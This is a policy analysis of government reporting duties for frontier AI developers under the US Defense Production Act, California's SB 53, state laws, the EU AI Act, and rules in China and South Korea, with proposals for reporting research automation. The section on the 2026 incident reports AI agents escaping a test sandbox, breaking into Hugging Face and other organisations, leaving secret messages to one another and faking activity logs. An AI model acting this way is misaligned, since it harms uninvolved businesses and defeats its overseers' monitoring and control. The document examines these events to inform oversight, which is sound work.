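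No court has decided whether BIS can require these reports under the Act, but the text supports its case. Section 705 allows the President to require reports "by regulation", which suggests that they can be regular, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. BIS's argument is strongest for hacking tests and the security of model weights. It is weaker for general-purpose models that no defence company uses, where BIS had to rely on what the models might do later. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and the encryption findings of December 2026 have since made the connection with defence much easier to show.

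A developer might also have cited the bar on duplicate requests. A few weeks before the proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let another part of the Commerce Department test their models, so they could have argued that the government already had the results. BIS could have answered that those agreements covered only two companies and did not require them to report training plans.

The second objection was the burden on companies. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to file, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that a company would have to keep filing for seven quarters after its last covered activity. Those filings would have been brief, since the company only had to confirm that it had nothing new to report. Even if BIS underestimated the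 hours by a factor of ten, the cost would have been small for companies that could afford a 100,000-chip cluster.

The risk of a leak was more serious. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. One agency would have held the training plans and security arrangements of every American frontier developer, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. The criminal penalties might deter an official from leaking the information but would do little to stop a foreign hacker.

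The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought the proposal asked for too little. Its comment on the rule called quarterly reporting a good first step but warned that a snapshot has limited use without more context. It also wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. This requirement would probably have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. BIS's proposal had no equivalent, so officials might not have learned of an accident on 16 July until October or later, unless they happened to ask.

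### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposed rule, which had cited the order as part of its legal authority. The rule's title still appeared in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), an article about the bureau's plans that September.

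The companies' answers to the January 2024 survey remain confidential. The public does not know how many companies replied, what they disclosed or whether any official used the information. A single survey would also have been of limited use for forecasting. The proposed quarterly reports would have been more useful, but they depended on an order that the next president opposed.

The revocation did not affect section 705. A 2025 Federal Register notice on the bureau's general clearance for surveys confirms that replies are mandatory and that questions may cover research and development. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. BIS could probably send AI developers a new questionnaire without a new law or executive order. Clayton's task force, which is considering mandatory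 reports of security incidents, could recommend such a questionnaire as a stopgap while Congress debates legislation.

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

On 5 December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire in six days. Congress has always given it an end date, and recent extensions have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September through the annual defence authorisation law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

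A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September set the Act's current expiry date (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026)). The Senate text of the bill moved the expiry to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)). The White House budget office has prepared for another stopgap, until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress might extend the Act again in that bill.

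A longer renewal has support but no clear route to passage. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the renewal to the House defence authorisation bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported that the Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October.

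It is unclear whether BIS could still demand information if the Act lapsed. Section 705 gives the President the power while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause, in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*, ends all but three listed sections of the part of the Act that contains section 705, and section 705 is not one of the three. The government could argue that Congress plainly meant the power to outlast the rest of the Act. A company unwilling to answer could reply that the two-year extension expired with section 705 itself. Even a short lapse could therefore delay a survey by giving companies a reason to go to court.

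The President also has a nearly identical power under a separate law on the armed forces, which PolicyRisk quotes. This power supports that law's defence-industry provisions, so the government would again have to connect its questions about AI to defence.

### Other sources of compulsory information

*AI Policy Levers*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, ranked ten existing US powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. Federal research spending came first, followed by foreign-investment restrictions and export controls. The review was right to rank export controls highly, but it ranked the Defense Production Act eighth, and the government later used that act in Executive Order 14110 to require information from frontier developers. The low ranking may partly reflect the review's focus on how the government could shape AI research, since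 a power that is weak for changing what companies do can still be useful for collecting information about them.

**Export licences.** A company that wants to sell controlled chips abroad has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it is selling, who is buying and how the buyer intends to use the chips. These files can show how much computing power foreign developers obtain legally, a figure that ChinaTalk's analysts had to estimate for China from public reports. In January 2026 BIS began to judge applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change probably makes the files more informative, since sellers have more reason to apply. The files still leave out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese factories, and they contain little about American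 developers, who need no export licence to buy chips at home.

Export controls could also have produced records about models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on model weights. A developer that needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad would have had to describe them to BIS. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). In March 2026 it withdrew a later draft rule on chip exports, probably because of disagreements within the administration, according to a former official cited by Freifeld (2026). BIS uses licence files to decide on exports, and there is no public evidence that it also uses them to forecast AI progress.

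**Foreign-investment review.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller stakes in them. It can ask what technology a company has, who its customers are and what access the investor would get. For an AI start-up raising money from a Gulf state's investment fund, the answers could include unpublished technical plans. The committee reviews only foreign deals, so a developer with purely American investors may never appear in its files. The filings are confidential, and there is no public sign that officials use them to track AI research. The committee's legal authority also comes from the Defense Production Act, but the section that grants it is one of the three exempt ones and would survive a lapse.

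In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have told officials who was renting American chips and for what, which satellite images and chip sales do not show. A Chinese developer that trains its models in a rented data centre in Virginia, for example, does not need to import any chips. A determined customer could still hide behind a shell company. The proposal does not appear to have taken effect.

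**Grants and contracts.** An agency that funds research can require progress reports, data and publication as a condition of the money. This works well for universities and national laboratories, which depend on federal funds but do little of the frontier work. The government can also use a contract with a frontier developer to ask for test results, security details or notice of changes to the model it is buying. Such terms would normally cover the product and not the company's wider research, and a developer that finds them too intrusive can decline the contract. Agencies collect this information to manage their own projects and purchases, and are not known to have combined it into an overview of the field.

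**Congressional subpoenas.** A committee of Congress can subpoena documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could legislate. It doesn't need a compute threshold or a link to defence, so it could demand a developer's internal forecasts, safety tests and records of AI research automation, which are among the most useful documents a government could obtain. Committees have questioned AI companies mostly through letters and hearings, and have not used subpoenas to build a regular record of research progress. A subpoena produces documents about the past, and a company can spend months negotiating over what to hand over. Committees may also publish what they receive, so a developer has more reason to resist a subpoena than a BIS survey with a legal promise of confidentiality.

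## Reporting laws now in force in US states, the European Union and Asia

Federal powers have produced no regular record of frontier AI research, so most of developers' current duties to report to governments come from state and foreign laws. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and South Korea's since 22 January. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. China has required companies to file details of some algorithms since 2022. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, but neither had taken effect by 5 December 2026.

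Legislators wrote most of these laws to prevent disasters or, in China, to control what the public sees. Some of the filings they require could also help forecasters.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

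The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The 2024 federal proposal left open whether this later training counted.

| What the developer provides | Who must provide it | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered developers | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery |
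| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Transparency report on a new model | All covered developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Public | By the day of deployment |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |

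A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

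The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

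Only the fourth can produce a report before anyone is harmed, so it matters most for early warning. The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more promising for a forecaster because they can cover models the public has never seen. If a developer began using a model like Claude Mythos Preview internally in February and assessed its risks, it would normally have to summarise that assessment for the state by about May, even if it never released the model. But the law sets no format or minimum content for these summaries and does not require compute figures or test scores, so two developers could file summaries that officials cannot compare.

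The summaries also have few readers. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 has no similar provision for the summaries. Federal analysts might therefore never see the summaries, which are the documents most likely to mention unreleased models that worry their own developers.

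Enforcement is weak relative to the listed duties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. The law defines incidents more broadly for this protection than for company reports: unauthorised access to model weights counts if it damages property, whereas the company has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. An employee might therefore tell the state about a theft that the company could lawfully leave unreported.

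The law partly addresses threshold drift. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the threshold. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and checks.

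| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

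New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Reports under the Illinois law will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The Illinois deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a company cannot delay the report by waiting for its investigation to finish.

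The Illinois audit is the first that any state has required. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the developer has complied with the law, but the state gets only a redacted copy of the report. Auditors will examine internal controls and departures from the rules, so they could uncover a neglected safety procedure. They do not have to record how quickly the developer's models are improving.

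Legislators in the other two states had also considered outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a duty to use third-party evaluators was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but left out of the final text. New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. California's officials therefore rely on what developers write about themselves, unless an employee or an outside investigator contradicts it.

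### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six hours.

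Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan large training runs well in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. Officials learn from it that a model exists or is in development, and roughly how large it is. The quarterly notices in the American proposal of 2024 would have given them more warning.

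The Act's technical documentation is more detailed. For every model above the threshold, a developer has to record:

- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the training data;
- the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed;
- the methods and results of its evaluations, including adversarial tests.

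OpenAI left much of this out of its public account of GPT-6 Astra. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, but they only have to hand it over if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. The public gets only the summary of training content, which gives sizes in wide ranges.

Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed:

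| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Grave damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events, so officials should learn far more from them than from California's short form. Meta has not signed the code and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

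Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through the developer's service or other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

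Two limits make these powers less useful for tracking research. The Commission can request information under Article 91 only to assess compliance, so it could not easily ask for a company's private forecasts. The duties also apply only when a developer places a model on the European market, so they may never cover a model that an American company keeps internal.

### China and South Korea

China requires companies to report on services they offer to the public. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing must describe the algorithm's type and purpose and include a self-assessment of risks.

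Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended the system to generative AI. Providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. Inspectors can require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Those answers could give Chinese officials a better view of domestic training methods than American officials get from any state law.

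The routine filings focus more on content. Under a 2024 national technical document, companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks that range from subversion of state power to discrimination. From the results, officials can learn how reliably a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but little about whether it could carry out AI research. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the Chinese public, so an internal model can fall outside the reporting rules, as it can in Europe.

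The regulator publishes lists of the services it has approved, and reported that it had approved 302 generative services by the end of 2024. Foreign analysts can use the lists to see which companies are launching services and in which provinces. The total is a poor measure of frontier progress because it counts a simple customer-service bot the same as a leading model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act relies on a compute threshold, which its implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose systems exceed it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry. If officials suspect a violation, they can demand documents and inspect premises.

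The highest fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that size is too small to make a frontier developer reveal something it wants to hide. Very few companies meet the law's threshold, so the ministry's best source of information on most Korean developers is probably its own funding and computing programmes.

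### The 2026 incident under each law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside. They used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

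Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's admission on 21 July. OpenAI later found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first thought, including customer environments at other infrastructure companies (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026).

California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53 (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). The Institute for Progress reached the same conclusion about SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

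That is almost certainly right for three of California's four kinds of incident. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the provisions on model weights and loss of control. The models' conduct matches the definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

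The provision on deception is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury or damage. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique, and escaping an isolated environment defeats a developer's controls.

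SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED argues that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, the law would not cover deception in much of the work where developers are most likely to encounter it.

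OpenAI could still argue in its defence that the agents faked their logs to cheat on the test, without meaning to fool the company's monitors. It could also argue that breaking into a site that hosts AI models does not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't define "materially", and no court has interpreted it. But Snow himself described this and similar cases at Anthropic and Meta as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into the live systems of uninvolved businesses on their own. Such break-ins seem relevant to the risk of a much larger cyberattack.

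The state may not have had all the evidence when it reached its view. METR's report appeared in late August, more than two weeks after the hearing. In the exchange about thresholds, Snow and the legislator questioning him discussed deaths, costs and compute, but not deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category.

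The Institute for Progress has a stronger case if disclosure means telling the public. Even a reportable incident would have gone to the state in confidence, and the public would have had to wait for an anonymised summary in 2027. Neither the RAISE Act nor the Illinois law could have required anything in July 2026, because neither was yet in force. The list of incidents in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely follows California's, and it also counts unauthorised access to model weights only if death or bodily injury results.

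In Europe the incident fits the Code of Practice better. Breaking into another company's production systems is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense, and the code allows five days for a first report. But the Act's exemption for research complicates this. Kodama and Chen quote its definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions.

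The exemption is a strong defence for the unreleased model. OpenAI never intended a real-world test, and it would be odd to treat a laboratory experiment as one because its containment failed. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, if the company had already put that model on the European market. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission could therefore argue that a company selling a model in Europe must account for what that model did in the company's own tests.

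The incident also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission would therefore find it difficult to fine OpenAI for late reporting in July, but it could still ask later how OpenAI contains the models it sells in Europe.

The Asian laws would probably have added little. China's filing rules do not cover research that a company has not offered to the Chinese public. South Korea requires a process for handling accidents, but its main duty to submit results does not require a report on a particular incident within a few days.

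### Deadlines and near misses

A shorter deadline would have made little difference to the reporting of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 19 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 22 July, the European code by 24 July and California's law by 3 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

OpenAI lost more time before it made the connection. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack and had not managed to fix the problem in time. If OpenAI had been required to report that behaviour, officials might have learned of it weeks before Hugging Face was hacked, and could have warned other developers to check their test environments.

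Other developers needed the warning that OpenAI's disclosure gave them. After it, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside contractor had left an internet connection open, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The models did not break out of their test environments or, according to the company, deceive anyone, so SB 53 would not have covered these cases even on a generous reading of its deception provision.

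If a law required a report of every near miss, the office receiving the reports would soon stop reading them, because agents misbehave in small ways all the time. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions in a single month. A narrower rule could require reports only when a model reaches a system outside its permitted environment, whether or not it does damage.

Several people involved now want broader duties. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI made the request a month after learning how dangerous a model can be before release.

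The change would close a smaller gap than it might seem. SB 53 already covers incidents with unreleased models, and its incident reports include whether internal use was involved. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has used 6 × 10^25 operations of a planned 2 × 10^26 could argue that its partly trained model does not yet count, even if the model has broken into another company's computer systems.

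### What governments have received so far

Little is publicly known about what SB 53 has produced. California has opened a portal where developers can file incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and members of the public can also report incidents (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He gave no number but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents. By then, a large developer on the default schedule should have sent about two quarterly summaries. Mission Local quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

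Snow also said that his office had briefed developers on their duties after the incidents and was still writing procedures for handling serious reports. The law had been in force for more than seven months. Developers may have met every quarterly deadline, but nobody outside the office can tell whether they did.

The first official count of incidents should appear in the first annual report, due on 1 January 2027. That date comes from the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, and it will omit companies' names. If there have been only one or two, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep readers from identifying the companies. A report of no incidents would be ambiguous, since it could mean that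 models caused no problems or that the definitions excluded the problems that occurred.

The documents that companies must publish have had a more visible effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group could make the accusation because OpenAI's commitments were public and could be compared with the release. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also announced an investigation into the July hack. SB 53 lets him seek penalties if a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework, so an incident that was not reportable could still lead to a case.

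The clearest result of Europe's reporting requirements so far is the public summary of training data, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Officials can also request technical documentation, which is much more detailed.

### Safety evidence and research forecasts

Most of these filings help officials judge whether a company manages risk well. Fewer show where research is heading.

| Information | Use for safety regulation | Use for forecasting research |
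|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | Identify serious failures that may recur elsewhere | Slight: few events and no regular series |
| California's summaries of internal risk | Show how a developer judges its own unreleased models | Potentially high, but with no standard format |
| Illinois audits | Test whether a developer follows the rules | Slight |
| EU notifications | Show which models need supervision | Moderate: number, timing and rough size of large models |
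| EU technical documentation | Lets officials check a developer's tests and methods | High for compute and design, if officials ask for it |
| Chinese filings | Help to control public content | Slight, unless inspectors ask about training |
| Korean risk reports | Show how developers handle risks and accidents | Slight |

The European documentation comes closest to what a forecaster needs. Suppose a developer records 4 × 10^26 FLOP for one model and, a year later, 2 × 10^26 for another with the same test scores. Its methods have become roughly twice as efficient, and an official with both files could calculate this without waiting for outside estimates. If the Commission requested the same figures from every developer each year, it could measure how fast the capability achievable at a given compute threshold was changing. It would have to justify each request as a check on compliance and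 could publish only combined results.

None of these laws requires a developer to report how it divides its compute between research and customers, how much of its research AI carries out, or how far its best internal model is ahead of its public ones. A California summary might mention some of this if the developer considered it relevant to catastrophic risk. A company whose research had doubled in speed without any accident could comply with all of these laws and never tell a government about the speedup.

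## How to design a report on AI research that government can use

A law requiring developers to report a speedup in their research would have to specify who reports, what they report, how often, to which office, how the reports are kept confidential, and how officials check them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes an early general scheme in which developers would report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. This could help developers manage their risks better and policymakers write better-targeted rules.

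The most detailed plan for reports on research itself came in August 2026 from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal safety standards and inspections for several kinds of risk, but only AI research automation gets its own programme of disclosures. ARI gives three reasons for this:

- Automated research could speed up progress on every other dangerous capability and outrun the schedule on which regulators revise their standards.
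- People oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so disclosure becomes harder to set up the longer a government waits.
- The evidence on whether automated research will accelerate or stall sits inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

### Who has to report

ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Only a handful of companies would qualify.

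The main competing definition comes from the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It divides developers into three tiers and gives larger developers more duties (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

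| Proposal | Compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 FLOP, used or intended | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

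The revenue tests matter for a company that does research and sells nothing. Suppose a start-up raises several billion dollars, spends $2 billion a year on AI and has no product. Under ARI's blueprint, it would file every quarter. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report safety incidents but not file the regular summaries of risk from internal use, which are required only of large developers. Such a company could be among the most important for a forecaster to follow.

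ARI also counts a model still in training if the developer intends to use 10^26 FLOP. This closes a gap in California's SB 53, whose definition arguably leaves out partly trained models. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap because it defines a frontier model in nearly the same words.

The two proposals handle threshold drift differently. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, adjust it, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to raise the threshold but not to lower it. As better methods let developers match today's frontier models with less compute, the department could not cover those developers without a new act of Congress. The sponsors were probably more worried that the law would cover too many ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. That concern is reasonable, but the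 money tests already address much of it.

### What the filing contains

ARI borrows its format from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American public companies send the SEC a financial report every quarter and a short notice when something important happens in between. Developers would report on research automation in four broad categories, of which ARI names only one (safety, evaluation and oversight). Congress would write the categories into law and leave the subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator.

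Each filing would be based on figures that an inspector could check against records. ARI's main example is the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category. Figures that a company has to estimate, such as the number of researcher hours its AI systems replaced, would only supplement these. This ranking is sensible because Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger gain in their own productivity than METR found in the company's overall progress.

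Developers would also report how well people supervise the automated work. ARI proposes four conditions for meaningful oversight:

- people can intervene, and do, before an AI system's output becomes part of wider research;
- the amount and speed of the output still let a supervisor assess each distinct action;
- the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review procedures give people real control over the system's decisions.

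A number accompanies these judgements: the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined.

The table below is a hypothetical company filing. ARI has not published a form, so the categories (apart from safety), the extra lines and all the figures are invented. An H100e-hour is one hour of work by a chip as fast as an Nvidia H100.

| Invented filing, Example AI | January–March 2028 | April–June 2028 |
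|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | 100 million H100e-hours | 120 million H100e-hours |
| Autonomous share: experiments | 18% | 31% |
| Autonomous share: writing and testing code | 52% | 58% |
| Autonomous share: preparing training data | 40% | 44% |
| Autonomous share: safety, evaluation and oversight | 22% | 24% |
| Autonomous outputs | 2 million | 5 million |
| Outputs examined by a human | 60,000 (3%) | 75,000 (1.5%) |
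| Average time per review | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Researcher hours replaced (company's estimate) | 400,000 | 900,000 |
| Notices of material change | None | One, on 16 May |

An official could see from these figures that the compute used for autonomous experiments roughly doubled, from 18 million H100e-hours in the first quarter (18% of 100 million) to about 37 million in the second (31% of 120 million). The number of human reviews rose by a quarter, but staff spent 5,000 hours on them, down from 6,000, while the output to be reviewed grew two and a half times. The official would have good reason to ask whether anyone was still checking the experiments properly.

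The filing would not show how fast the company's models were improving, because ARI's list does not include the yearly gain in efficiency or test scores for unreleased models. A regulator could add them. Without them, an official would know that machines were doing more of the research but would have to guess whether the research was going faster.

### When developers report

Quarterly reports suit forecasting because officials can compare one period with the next. For early warning, ARI adds a notice that a developer must file within four business days of discovering a material change in its research automation. The notice must include any safety measures that the change has triggered under the developer's own rules.

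Because the clock starts at discovery, a company that measured its automation only once a quarter could take up to three months to discover an increase. A regulator could prevent this by requiring weekly measurement, which should be easy for companies that already log their agents' work. ARI also does not define "material". One possible rule is to treat an increase of at least ten percentage points in any category since the last filing as material. Under that rule, the 13-point increase in Example AI's experiments category would have triggered a notice.

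The pending bills set deadlines of three to 15 days for reporting incidents. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. His bill would allow seven days, and developers could file a short first report and add details later. For the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

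Moran's list of reportable events includes evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems. A developer would therefore have to report some test results even if nothing had gone wrong, which no state law requires. However, this duty works better for one dramatic discovery than for a gradual trend, because a company that had already reported that its model could speed up research might have no obvious reason to report again when the speedup doubled.

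### Which office receives the reports

Most of the proposals would send reports to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive them. ARI would accept either a single authority or several federal bodies as the recipient. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, so an analyst who studies Chinese developers could compare them with American ones.

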